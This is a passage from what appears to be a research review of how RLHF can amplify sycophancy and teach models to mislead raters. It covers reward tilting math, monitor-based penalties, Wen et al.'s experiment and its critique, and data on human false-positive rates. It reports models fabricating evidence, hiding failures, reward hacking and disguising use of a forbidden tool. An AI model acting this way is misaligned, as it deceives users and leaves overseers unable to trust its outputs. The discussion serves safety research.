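Lang and colleagues' theorem concerns the policy with the highest observed return, so an advantage of 0.01 points counts as much as one of 10 points. The size of the advantage matters once developers limit how far the policy may drift from the base policy, as most do. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) calculate how much the size matters under such a limit.

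Their subject is sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief, but the mathematics applies to any behaviour. They take the learned reward as fixed, leaving aside for the moment how raters' biases get into it. If training maximises that reward minus a penalty for drift, the ideal result has a known form:

π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y))

Each output's new probability is its original probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. Shapira and colleagues use β to measure optimisation pressure. They give the drift penalty a weight of 1/β, so a large β means a weak penalty, the reverse of Wang and colleagues' usage.

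Theorem 1 gives the resulting change in a behaviour g, where g might be 1 for a misleading output and 0 for any other:

change in the average of g = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / average of exp(βr)

The covariance and the average are both over the base policy's outputs. Training makes a behaviour more common if, in those outputs, it tends to go with a high value of exp(βr), and less common if it tends to go with a low one. Corollary 2 applies this to behaviours that an output either has or lacks. An equivalent way to write the result is

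new odds = old odds × m₁ / m₀

where m₁ is the average of exp(βr) over outputs with the behaviour and m₀ is the average over outputs without it.

Suppose every misleading output earns a reward of 1, every honest output earns 0.5, and the base policy misleads the rater 0.1% of the time.

| Optimisation pressure (β) | Odds multiplied by | New rate of misleading outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
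| 10 | 148 | 13% |
| 20 | 22,026 | 96% |

The advantage is half a point in every row. Misleading is rare under light pressure but becomes the main behavior under heavy pressure. When rewards are uniform like this, how often the policy misleads depends on β multiplied by the advantage, so a policy at β = 20 with an advantage of only 0.05 would also mislead the rater 0.27% of the time.

A rare opportunity to lie can still matter because the formula applies to each situation separately. The lie in the earlier example earns an extra point in only one situation out of 10,000, so it barely changes the average reward. But in that situation it has a full point's advantage, and its odds grow by a factor of exp(β) regardless of what the policy does in the other 9,999.

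This result strongly supports the pessimists, but it assumes an ideal policy that can change its behaviour in one situation without affecting any other. A neural network uses the same parameters in every situation, so thousands of rewards for honesty may influence what it does in the exceptional case. The formula also describes where training ends up, not how quickly it gets there. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they assume exact optimisation and a reward model trained on unlimited data, and that limits on a real model's capacity and computing time could alter the effect.

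#### When honest work can also score highly

The result is very different if some honest outputs earn as much as the misleading ones. If half of the honest outputs earn 1 and the other half earn 0, their average reward is still 0.5. But at β = 20, the odds of misleading the rater only double, and the rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.2% instead of to 96%. Strong pressure favors the highest-scoring outputs, and almost all of those were honest to begin with.

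The break-even formula uses only the average reward for honest work, which isn't enough to predict what strong optimisation will do. We also need to know whether the policy can find an honest output that earns full marks. If it can, misleading the evaluator may stay rare even though it earns twice as much on average. The dangerous tasks are those where no honest output scores well, such as tasks the policy can't do, where the only honest output is to admit failure.

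Comparing average rewards can also give the wrong answer in the other direction. Suppose every honest output earns 0.6, while half of the misleading outputs earn 1 and the other half earn −1. Misleading the rater earns 0 on average, and its 50% success rate is well below the break-even rate of 80%. At β = 20, the share of misleading outputs still rises from 0.1% to about 60%, because training favours the ones that work and suppresses the ones that don't. Shapira and colleagues note more generally that a few outputs with very high rewards can reverse the direction of the change.

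Training can favour misleading outputs even when most attempts to mislead fail, but only if the reward distinguishes successful attempts from unsuccessful ones. If raters catch a random half of attempts that are otherwise alike, a reward model can only give them all the same middling score, and the break-even formula applies. If raters consistently miss a particular kind of misleading output, the reward model can learn to score that kind highly, and optimisation can then select it.

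#### A test without further training

Shapira and colleagues tested the predicted direction of change with best-of-N sampling, in which a model produces N outputs and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. A larger N means more optimisation pressure, and a covariance formula like the one above describes the effect exactly.

In one experiment, researchers took factual questions and added a sign of a false belief, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer. For each question, they measured whether the reward model gave higher average scores to answers that agreed with the user or to answers that corrected the mistake. They then applied best-of-N sampling to a model's own answers. A larger N made sycophantic answers more common on questions where agreement had scored higher, and less common where correction had.

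This is good evidence that optimisation can make the same model more or less sycophantic, depending on what the reward favours. It is weaker evidence about what reinforcement learning does to a network, since best-of-N sampling doesn't change the model's parameters. The researchers also report that a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than its instruction-tuned starting point, as they would expect, but this is a single comparison and the difference could have other causes.

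### How large a penalty must be

If a reward advantage is the problem, a large enough deduction should remove it. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest one that stops training from making a behaviour more common:

smallest deduction = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

If the ratio is below 1, no deduction is necessary. In the example where misleading outputs all earn 1 and honest ones all earn 0.5, the required deduction is 0.5 at every level of pressure, the same size as the advantage. This deduction keeps misleading outputs at their original rate of 0.1% rather than eliminating them. Developers would also have to detect the behaviour during training, and Shapira and colleagues warn that a policy could learn to exploit a detector's mistakes.

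Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, train a monitor alongside the agent. The monitor reads the full record of what the agent did, including the parts the evaluator never sees, and reports any deception it finds. A separate verifier checks whether the record supports the report. If it does, the monitor receives a reward and the agent receives a penalty of λ times the verifier's score.

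With a perfect verifier, Li and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of this game is honest if each deceptive policy π meets the condition

expected penalty > [J_obs(π) − J(π)] − [J_obs(π*) − J(π*)]

where π* is an honest policy with the highest true return. An equilibrium here means that the monitor reports as well as it can and the agent does as well as it can against that monitor. The right-hand side is how much more the evaluator overestimates the deceptive policy than the honest one.

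In the CUDA example with even odds, that difference is 1.5 points. Half of the installations fail, so if the monitor reports exactly those runs, the penalty for each hidden failure must exceed 3 points. A penalty above 2 points would be enough to make honest logging score higher, because hiding errors looks only 1 point better than logging them. Li and colleagues' condition requires a larger penalty because it also counts the true return that the deceptive policy gives up.

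For tasks with rewards between 0 and 1, Li and colleagues recommend any λ above 1, so that a confirmed report with the highest score cancels whatever the agent gained. This works if the monitor catches nearly everything. If it catches only 5% of attempts on the hard task from the start of this section, where h = 0.1, λ has to exceed 18. This agrees with the earlier figure of 17 for c, because their scheme subtracts the penalty from the 1 point of reward the agent had already received, leaving a net loss of 17.

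A version of the theorem also covers a verifier that makes mistakes. The verifier's average score for any report must be wrong by less than half the reward for a correct report, so that the monitor still earns more by reporting accurately. The penalty must also be large enough after allowing for those errors.

Their experiments give the condition some support. In one, language-model agents answered questions by searching for information, but could also use a forbidden tool that revealed the correct answers. Reinforcement learning on task success alone raised use of the tool from under 1% to nearly 100% in all three models tested. When agents that had learned this shortcut were then trained with an adapting monitor, their use of the tool fell to about zero. One of the fixed monitors left it near 100% in two models and at 37% in the third. Li and colleagues also compared six versions of the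 verifier. With the four whose estimated error was below the theoretical limit, the agent ended up using the tool less than 0.5% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the two above the limit.

However, the agents mostly cheated without hiding it. After ordinary reinforcement learning, they presented forbidden answers as the result of a normal web search in only about 5% to 15% of cases. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a well-aimed penalty can remove the incentive to take a shortcut than that it can stop a policy from misleading people.

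The forbidden tool was also easy to detect because every use of it appeared in the record. A monitor can similarly check what the agent ran to confirm a hidden installation failure. It would have much more trouble with a persuasive business plan whose flaws don't appear in the record. If nobody can verify the deception, the expected penalty is close to zero no matter how large λ is.

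## How often human raters are fooled on hard tasks

The break-even calculation requires a value for q, the chance that an attempt to mislead the rater succeeds. To estimate it, researchers choose tasks whose answers they already know, show people a model's outputs without those answers, and count how often people misjudge the outputs. Ordinary training data can't be used for this because they record what raters approved but not whether the raters were right.

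### Which mistakes to count

Suppose a rater judges 80 correct outputs and 20 wrong ones, and approves 76 of the correct ones and 10 of the wrong ones. The rater has made 14 mistakes in 100 judgments, an overall error rate of 14%. But the rater approved 10 of the 20 wrong outputs, a false positive rate of 50%. That rate is closer to q because it measures how likely a wrong output is to be approved.

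A rater can be fairly accurate overall and still have a very high false positive rate. If 75% of a model's answers are correct, a rater who approves every answer is 75% accurate but has a false positive rate of 100%.

Developers often have several people judge the same output and treat agreement as a sign of quality. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) points out that agreement can't reveal a blind spot that the raters share. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), programmers judged whether programs worked. Two programmers' judgments had a correlation of 0.63 with each other, but only 0.49 with whether the program was correct. If they had made their mistakes independently, the correlation between two of them would have been about 0.24 (0.49 × 0.49), so they must often have made the same mistakes.

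A reviewer can notice a flaw and approve the work anyway, so a false positive doesn't always mean the reviewer was fooled. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) reports that one AI model accepted 28 plausible but wrong changes to programs and named the defect in 16 of those reviews. Studies of people that record only a verdict can't show which false positives came from reviewers who missed the flaw.

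### Why training can raise the rate without changing the rater

The false positive rate depends on which wrong outputs the rater sees. Suppose 90% of a model's wrong outputs have obvious flaws, which the rater misses 10% of the time, and the other 10% have subtle flaws, which the rater misses 90% of the time. The false positive rate is then 18%.

Now suppose that a reward model has learned these approval rates and assigns rewards of 0.1 and 0.9 to the two kinds of output. Under Shapira and colleagues' formula, with an optimisation pressure of β = 5, training multiplies the odds of a subtle flaw by about 55. Subtle flaws now account for 86% of the wrong outputs, and the false positive rate is 79%, even though the rater is as careful as before. A false positive rate measured on a model's ordinary mistakes can therefore be much lower than the rate for the same model after training on human approval.

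Training may also make wrong outputs rarer. If their share falls from 50% to 10% while the false positive rate rises from 40% to 60%, the share of all outputs that fool the rater falls from 20% to 6%. The questions the model still gets wrong will also tend to be harder, and raters would make more mistakes on those anyway. A fair comparison of false positive rates has to use questions the model gets wrong both before and after training.

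### Wen and colleagues' experiment

Wen and colleagues made this comparison on two tasks. One came from QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). They cut each question down to two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The other came from APPS, a set of difficult programming problems averaging 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests.

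For QuALITY, 35 people hired through the freelancing site Upwork could read the passage and had three minutes for each judgment. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. For APPS, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers had started with 45 and 20 people and dropped those who were careless, cheated or simply agreed with the model. They didn't tell the raters which outputs came from the trained model, and they paid more for correct judgments. So these raters were probably more motivated than the ordinary users whose votes developers sometimes collect.

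Training used substitutes for human judgment, and the raters took no part in it. For QuALITY, one reward model had learned from people's evaluations of answers and arguments in an earlier study, and another from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in APPS, because they had found in a pilot study that raters relied on a few simple tests, averaging 2.4 per program. Both policies were small language models with about 7 billion parameters, trained with PPO.

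| Task and source of reward | Overall error rate, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, reward model for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The abstract reports increases in false positives of 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS, both measured in percentage points. In relative terms, a wrong answer on QuALITY became about 59% more likely to be approved, and a wrong program on APPS about 62% more likely. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The raters who were wrong 58.5% of the time did worse than chance, since guessing randomly between two options would produce an error rate of 50%.

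Wen and colleagues checked some other explanations. A few gullible raters didn't cause the result, because between 71% and 90% of raters made more mistakes on the trained model's outputs, depending on the setting. The statistical evidence is weakest for programming, with only ten raters and a p-value of 0.049. The raters didn't try less hard either. On QuALITY, they used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. On APPS, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

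#### What had changed in the outputs

The QuALITY model made up evidence both before and after training. Before training, this evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, but the trained model supplied plausible statistics and quotations. Its arguments also became more consistent. The untrained model might begin an argument by defending one option and end by defending the other, which made the argument easy to reject.

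The trained programming model wrote code with fewer functions and more complicated control flow. Raters who couldn't follow the logic relied on their own tests, which the code tended to pass. One program passed all four of a rater's tests, and the rater was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the tests in APPS.

This fits the definition of misleading behaviour, but little here suggests strategic deception. A policy rewarded for passing two easy tests will learn to pass easy tests, and people also write easy tests. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. It was very good at detecting flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but little better than guessing on this policy's programs. The policy may have had no internal signal of deceit, or the probe may have missed it.

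Wen and colleagues then repeated the training with a reward for being correct, and had people judge a subset of 160 questions. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with a reward that imitated human approval. This is good evidence that the choice of reward affects how convincing wrong outputs become under reinforcement learning.

### The missing stories

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (December 2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported serious problems with the original paper's training. When they reran its code, their trained policies almost always gave the same letter, A or B, whatever the question.

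The code cut each QuALITY story to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the policy. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to check the shortened stories, it judged that they lacked enough information to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward models received none of the story, only the question, the two options and the policy's argument.

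The policy had almost no honest way to earn more reward, because it couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't have recognised it. Training instead made the policy's arguments sound better, which could still raise its reward.

Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the three settings, QuALITY with the general reward model. They gave the whole story to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

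They also ran the new setup with the stories cut and hidden again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that access to the story produced most of the improvement. But accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose, whereas it had when they reran the original code. They therefore go too far when they attribute the reward hacking in the original simulation entirely to the missing text. Removing the text again didn't bring it back, so the older model or some other difference must have contributed. Their definition of reward hacking also requires accuracy to fall as reward rises. This excludes a policy whose accuracy stays at chance while its arguments become more persuasive, even though such a policy could fool people more often.

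The original team replied that the limits were deliberate. They said that people with little time can't check a long article for every answer, so a reward model that never sees the article is a realistic stand-in for them. They added that judges in earlier research hadn't seen the full text either, and that common reinforcement-learning software also truncates long inputs. Chandna and colleagues responded that the earlier judges had other help in checking an argument, and that the original paper doesn't mention these limits.

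The reply is partly persuasive, because real raters approve things they haven't checked. But the raters in this experiment had the passage and three minutes to search it, so the reward model was less able to check answers than the people it stood in for. A developer who noticed that a policy couldn't read the text it was being questioned on would normally fix that.

The critique is less damaging to the programming result. About 30% of the problem descriptions were truncated in the policy's input, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. Chandna and colleagues didn't fix these problems and rerun the experiment, so nobody knows how much of the 18-point increase would remain.

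They also did not repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues' raters approved 65% to 70% of the wrong QuALITY answers after training, even with the passage available, and no bug in the training code changes that. Those figures are still good evidence that people can be fooled most of the time by outputs that training has made persuasive, though they are weak evidence that a well-built training process would produce such outputs.

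Even without new raters, the repaired experiment limits how often raters could have been fooled. The policy was wrong 28% of the time, so raters could have approved wrong answers in at most 28% of its outputs. In the original version of this setting, about half of the answers were wrong and raters approved 70% of those, or roughly 35% of all outputs. The repaired policy might still be very convincing when it is wrong.

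### Experts and longer checks

Wen and colleagues' raters were in a hurry, and most weren't specialists in what they judged. But more expertise and time help less than one might hope.

Huang and colleagues tested experts on reports that AI systems had written by searching and combining scientific literature. Each expert had published a peer-reviewed paper as first author in the relevant area and chose the reports they felt most confident judging. Among the claims the experts checked, the researchers hid some whose correctness they already knew. They made most of these by inserting a realistic error, such as a reversed cause and effect or a missing qualification, into a genuine sentence. The experts knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

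Huang and colleagues' experts judged 60.8% of the 143 hidden claims correctly. Of those claims, 120 contained planted errors, so an expert who rejected everything would have scored 84%. Huang and colleagues don't report a false positive rate (the share of false claims accepted) for this test, but we can calculate its possible range if the score counts only whether an expert accepted or rejected a claim. The experts made 56 mistakes. If they wrongly rejected all 23 true claims, they accepted 33 of the false ones, or about 28%. If they made no mistakes on the true claims, they accepted 56 of the false ones, or about 47%. These rates are about the same as Wen and colleagues' rates before training, although Huang and colleagues' experts were much better qualified. The planted errors came from researchers rather than from a policy trained to win approval, so the comparison doesn't show how experts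 would do against optimised outputs.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people more time. In their second study, 106 freelancers answered questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, knowing that its answers were usually but not always correct, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They ended with the right answer 74% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-4 alone.

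The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident whenever they found support for any part of the answer, including parts that didn't affect whether it was right. Offering some participants $15 for each correct answer didn't prevent this.

A comparison group of ten people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers. They were right 73% of the time on average, but individual scores ranged from 50% to 90%, while those who had seen the answers mostly scored close to 75%. Ten people are too few to establish much, but this is the pattern to expect if seeing the answer leads people to repeat the model's mistakes instead of making their own. That would make their ratings worse for training even at the same accuracy, because shared mistakes don't average out across raters.

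#### People without special knowledge

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 420 people online to answer questions from nine sources. Individuals correctly answered 51.5% of difficult QuALITY questions, 38.3% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond and 9.5% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert problems. Such raters often couldn't rely on knowing the answer. These figures don't translate directly into false positive rates, however, because someone who can't solve a problem may still notice that a proposed solution contradicts itself.

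Xu and colleagues also took majority votes, which correct mistakes made by a minority of raters but not those that most raters share. Voting raised accuracy on QuALITY from 51.5% to 61.1%, so many of the mistakes there were probably made by a minority. On SHADE-Arena, where the task is to recognise hidden sabotage by an AI agent, voting lowered accuracy slightly, from 43.8% to 42.2%. Raters may have overlooked the same signs, or they may have been guessing. In either case, adding more raters of the same kind wouldn't have helped.

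### What AI help changes

Developers can give raters an AI assistant, but the average results vary. A policy gains from misleading a rater only where the assistant fails to expose it, so those failures matter more than the average.

| Task | Accuracy without the help | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in research reports, judged by specialists (Huang and colleagues) | 60.8% | 80.4% after checking one AI system's verdicts, 90.9% after three |
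| Law, surgery and Lojban, with GPT-4's answer shown (Recchia and colleagues) | 74% | 73% with questions to research, also written by GPT-4 |
| Mixed questions on which the AI was least confident (Xu and colleagues) | 28.4% | 38.3% with the AI's two likeliest answers and its reasons |

Huang and colleagues' specialists improved the most. In each round, they compared their earlier verdicts with those of an AI system that had searched the literature, and changed their minds only if its evidence was better. In the published first-round results, the experts' accuracy rose from 62% to 92% on the hidden claims that the AI judged correctly, and fell from 59% to 49% on those it got wrong. The experts kept most of the correct judgments that the AI disputed, but never corrected their initial errors when the AI was also wrong. The overall gain was large mainly because the AI was right on 73% of the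 claims.

Xu and colleagues found a similar difference. Their assistance raised accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. Splitting questions into smaller tasks helped people with QuALITY but not with detecting deception. The AI that split the questions asked about the topic of a conversation, such as gardening, but never whether the other AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

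In Recchia and colleagues' first study, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, which had answered one of the four incorrectly when asked beforehand. On that question, 120 people (62.5%) failed to reach the right answer. Of the 72 who succeeded, 20 had been talking to a model that now supported the correct option, and 40 had noticed contradictions in what it said or used its statements to work out the answer. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions wouldn't work against a model that deceived competently. Showing people an argument for each option before the conversation made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but didn't improve their overall accuracy.

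Raters' accuracy depends a good deal on the form of help they get. In the fact-checking experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), showing people a list of evidence without the assistant's verdict raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the assistant was right, and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Other forms of help led people to rely on the assistant too much, so they helped most when it was right but also did the most harm when it was wrong.

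Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, reached much the same conclusion with documents. Their participants checked facts that an AI had extracted from articles about endangered animals. The researchers had made about 30% of these facts wrong. Some participants had the full article, some had the three most relevant paragraphs, and some had an explanation from a language model told to justify the answer. The paragraphs saved time with little loss of accuracy. The explanations also saved time, but people who read them caught fewer errors. Raters are in the same position when a policy argues for its own answer.

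An assistant can help reviewers when the documents contain the answer. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for people reviewing court cases that one side hadn't contested. The assistant improved their accuracy by 6.0% and cut the time they spent on each legal requirement by more than 25%. They checked for a short list of specified requirements, such as whether the documents showed who owned a debt, and the assistant cited the relevant passages.

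These assistants all made mistakes for ordinary reasons, and none of the experiments trained a policy to exploit those mistakes. Raters may therefore make more errors than these experiments found, with or without an assistant, when they judge outputs optimised for approval.

### Tasks with no known error rate

The programs in Wen and colleagues' study were short solutions to self-contained problems. A change to a large commercial program may pass every test and still be wrong because of something the tests don't cover. The recent measurements of code review discussed here used AI reviewers, so they are only weak evidence about human reviewers. In one very small experiment, *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports that an AI reviewer caught all five textbook bugs every time. For bugs that broke a convention of a specialised field, such as how insurers divide an annual premium, its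 detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%. A human reviewer who doesn't know the convention can't find such a bug by reading more carefully.

The same difficulty arises with research. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged criticisms that AI systems had made of published papers. One scientist thought a criticism about a missing check seemed correct but admitted to not having read all of the code, which could have contained the check. Another checked an AI reviewer's claims by asking a different AI tool. These judgments may have been reasonable, but nobody can count how many were wrong without doing the work the scientists skipped.

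The false positive rate is also unknown for business strategies, policy advice, long-term forecasts and research plans. The right answer will take years to emerge for some of them and may never emerge for others, because nobody will learn what the rejected plan would have achieved. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that fluent language and citations strongly influence how people evaluate a model's answers and can hide factual errors. Business plans contain these cues as much as factual answers do, but raters have less to check the plans against.

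Researchers can partly get around the lack of an answer key by planting errors, as Huang and colleagues did, or by paying for an exhaustive audit of a small sample. Planted errors measure how well raters catch the kinds of mistake researchers thought to plant. An audit can find other kinds, but only those the auditors can recognise. If the rater and the auditors both missed that a model had secretly charged its computing costs to another team, as in Cotra's example, the auditors would record the rater's approval as correct.

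## Whether reward models magnify or smooth out raters' mistakes

Premise 2 of the pessimistic argument is that the reward signal preserves raters' mistakes. In most RLHF systems, that signal comes from a reward model trained on raters' judgments, so the premise is a claim about what reward models learn. Some of the raters' mistakes average out in training, but the reward model reproduces others unchanged and adds errors of its own.

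### Random mistakes and blind spots

Suppose raters repeatedly compare an honest answer with a misleading one. When they pay attention, they choose the honest answer 80% of the time, so the Bradley–Terry model scores it ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39 points, higher. If they click at random on 40% of the comparisons, the honest answer still wins 68% of the time, and its lead shrinks to 0.75. Even with 90% random clicks, it would lead by 0.12. Random mistakes like these can't turn a reward for honesty into a reward for misleading, but they weaken it, so developers need more comparisons to detect it.

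Mistakes in a blind spot all favour the same kind of answer, so more data only reinforces the reward model's wrong ranking. If raters choose the misleading answer 40% of the time, the reward model scores it 0.41 points below the honest answer. If they choose it 60% of the time, it scores 0.41 points above. The table applies the training formula from Shapira and colleagues to a policy that initially misleads the rater 0.1% of the time, with an optimisation pressure of β = 20.

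| How often raters choose the misleading answer | Its learned advantage | Odds multiplied by | New rate of misleading outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.41 | 0.0003 | 0.00003% |
| 51% | +0.04 | 2.2 | 0.22% |
| 60% | +0.41 | 3,325 | 77% |

A policy that maximised the reward with no limit on drift would mislead the rater every time, whether 51% or 60% of raters were fooled. With the limit, a bare majority of fooled raters has little effect. These percentages describe choices between two answers, so we can't directly substitute false positive rates from studies in which people judged one output at a time.

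Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested how random mistakes affect reward models. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained much smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its choices between pairs of answers, then used the small models to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts. In one version, they added the randomness that the Bradley–Terry model assumes, which reversed 33.6% of the choices. The highest true reward they could reach still rose with the amount of data along the same kind of curve as without the added randomness, although the fit was slightly worse.

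A one-third error rate in the labels is less drastic than it sounds, because this kind of noise mostly reverses choices between answers of similar quality. The raters in the experiment also had no blind spots, so the result supports the idea that reward models smooth out mistakes only when those mistakes are random.

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, study a learner that receives one judgment from each of n raters in each of T rounds. In their setup, ω limits how far any rater's choice probabilities may differ, in total, from those of an ideal rater. The smallest loss of reward that a learner can guarantee, compared with following the best policy throughout, grows roughly as √(T/n) + ω, so hiring more raters reduces the first term but not the second.

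Suppose there are 10,000 rounds, and in 1% of them each rater's chance of choosing the misleading answer is 50 percentage points too high. Then ω is 50. Ignoring constants and logarithms, going from one rater to 100 cuts the first term from 100 to 10 but leaves the second at 50. Shi and colleagues also construct a worst case in which a learner that pools all the judgments and treats them as unbiased loses about ω√T, or 5,000 here. Pooling judgments without accounting for bias can therefore do far more damage than the size of the bias suggests.

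Whether a bias does lasting harm depends on whether it changes which behaviour looks best. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a harmless bias, where a reward model overrates every output by the same amount and so still ranks them all correctly. In *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) split each rater's feedback into the true reward, a systematic bias and random noise. They prove that if the bias makes a worse action look best, a learner that succeeds in maximising the feedback keeps losing a fixed amount of true reward at every step.

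They propose occasionally checking raters against something the system can verify, such as a safety constraint or a known fact, and giving less weight to those who fail. They report that this recovers the right policy even when 80% of the raters are biased. But the method only works if some raters do better on these checks than others, so it can't remove a blind spot they all share.

### When the reward model can recognise a blind spot

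A reward model gives similar scores to cases it can't tell apart, which can protect a policy from raters' mistakes. Suppose raters choose the misleading answer 90% of the time in blind-spot cases and 20% of the time in other cases, and blind-spot cases make up 10% of the comparisons.

| What the reward model can recognise | Advantage of misleading in the cases it recognises | Advantage in the rest |
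|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | −0.99 |
| 80% of blind-spot cases, with 5% of other cases mistaken for them | +0.61 | −1.29 |
| Every blind-spot case, with no false alarms | +2.20 | −1.39 |

In the first row, the reward model learns only that raters choose the misleading answer 27% of the time overall, so it scores the honest answer higher everywhere, including in the cases where nearly all the raters were fooled. In the last row, it reproduces the raters' mistakes exactly. The middle row shows that a reward model can reward misleading answers in the blind spot even if it identifies those cases imperfectly.

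To reproduce raters' mistakes, a reward model only needs some feature that correlates with their choices. It also doesn't have to represent the fact that the raters are wrong. For example, the programmers in Wen and colleagues' study struggled with code with complicated control flow, and a reward model trained on such judgments could pick up that pattern without being able to check what the code does.

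Pooling can also spread a mistake. With the same raters, once blind-spot cases exceed about 43% of the comparisons, a reward model that can't distinguish them from ordinary cases favours misleading in both. At 50%, misleading has a 0.20-point advantage even in the ordinary cases, which raters judge well. Pooling therefore protects the policy only while the cases that fool raters are fairly uncommon, and a rare blind spot does the most harm when the reward model can distinguish it.

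### Measuring the reward for agreement

Shapira and colleagues work out when raters' biases produce a reward for sycophancy. For a prompt that contains a user's false belief, they divide the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. For every pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, they convert the rate at which raters choose the agreeing answer into log-odds. They then average these log-odds across all pairs to get a quantity, B.

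Theorem 4 shows that when a Bradley–Terry model can reproduce the raters' choice rates exactly, the learned reward is higher on average for agreement than for correction if and only if B is positive. The theorem leaves out the errors that real reward models make, so it isolates the effect of the raters' preferences.

A majority preference for agreement isn't enough to make B positive. Suppose nine-tenths of the agreeing answers beat a correction 70% of the time, while the remaining tenth are absurd and win only once in 10,000 comparisons. Raters then choose agreement in 63% of comparisons, but B is about −0.16 because the absurd answers lose so heavily. This exception offers little protection in practice, because the average reward determines the direction of change only under very light optimisation pressure. Even at β = 1, training would roughly double the odds of agreement, because it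 can drop the absurd answers and keep the popular ones.

Theorem 5 allows for a Bradley–Terry model that doesn't fit the raters' choices exactly. Let ε be its average error in predicting how often raters choose agreement over correction, and suppose all the actual and predicted rates lie between δ and 1 − δ. Then

average reward gap in favour of agreement ≥ B − ε / [δ(1 − δ)]

With δ = 0.1 and an average error of 2 percentage points, B must exceed 0.22 to guarantee a reward for agreement. If raters chose agreement 60% of the time in every pairing, B would be 0.41, which is high enough. With an average error of 5 points, the threshold rises to 0.56, so the guarantee no longer holds for those raters. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with four answers in which B is positive but the learned reward favours correction, so a poor fit can accidentally cancel a bias.

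The researchers then measured how often real reward models favour agreement. The prompts came from SycophancyEval, which they had also used for the best-of-N test. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and suggests that it can. For each prompt, the researchers instructed a language model to write 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that put accuracy first. Three public reward models, trained on human comparisons, scored all the answers.

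Agreement received the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. It was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" These measurements correctly predicted the direction of change in the best-of-N test, which used a different model's outputs.

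These figures are good evidence that a reward for sycophancy is common, but not that it comes from the raters. Shapira and colleagues didn't measure raters' choices on the same prompts, so some of the preference may come from the reward models' own errors. The two sets of instructions may also have produced different writing styles, and a reward model might have preferred the agreeing answers for their encouraging tone. Also, not every prompt contains a factual dispute. For example, one user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

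On the other 60% to 70% of prompts, the same reward models favoured correction. A policy that could tell the two groups of prompts apart would get the most reward by correcting users in one group and agreeing with them in the other. It would mislead users selectively rather than favour falsehood in general.

### Students that outperform their supervisors

Researchers who expect training to smooth out raters' mistakes can point to weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker one's flawed labels and ends up more accurate than its supervisor. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) as a way to study how people might supervise models more capable than themselves. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the usual procedure:

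1. Train a small model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have it label new examples, and train a large model on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done.

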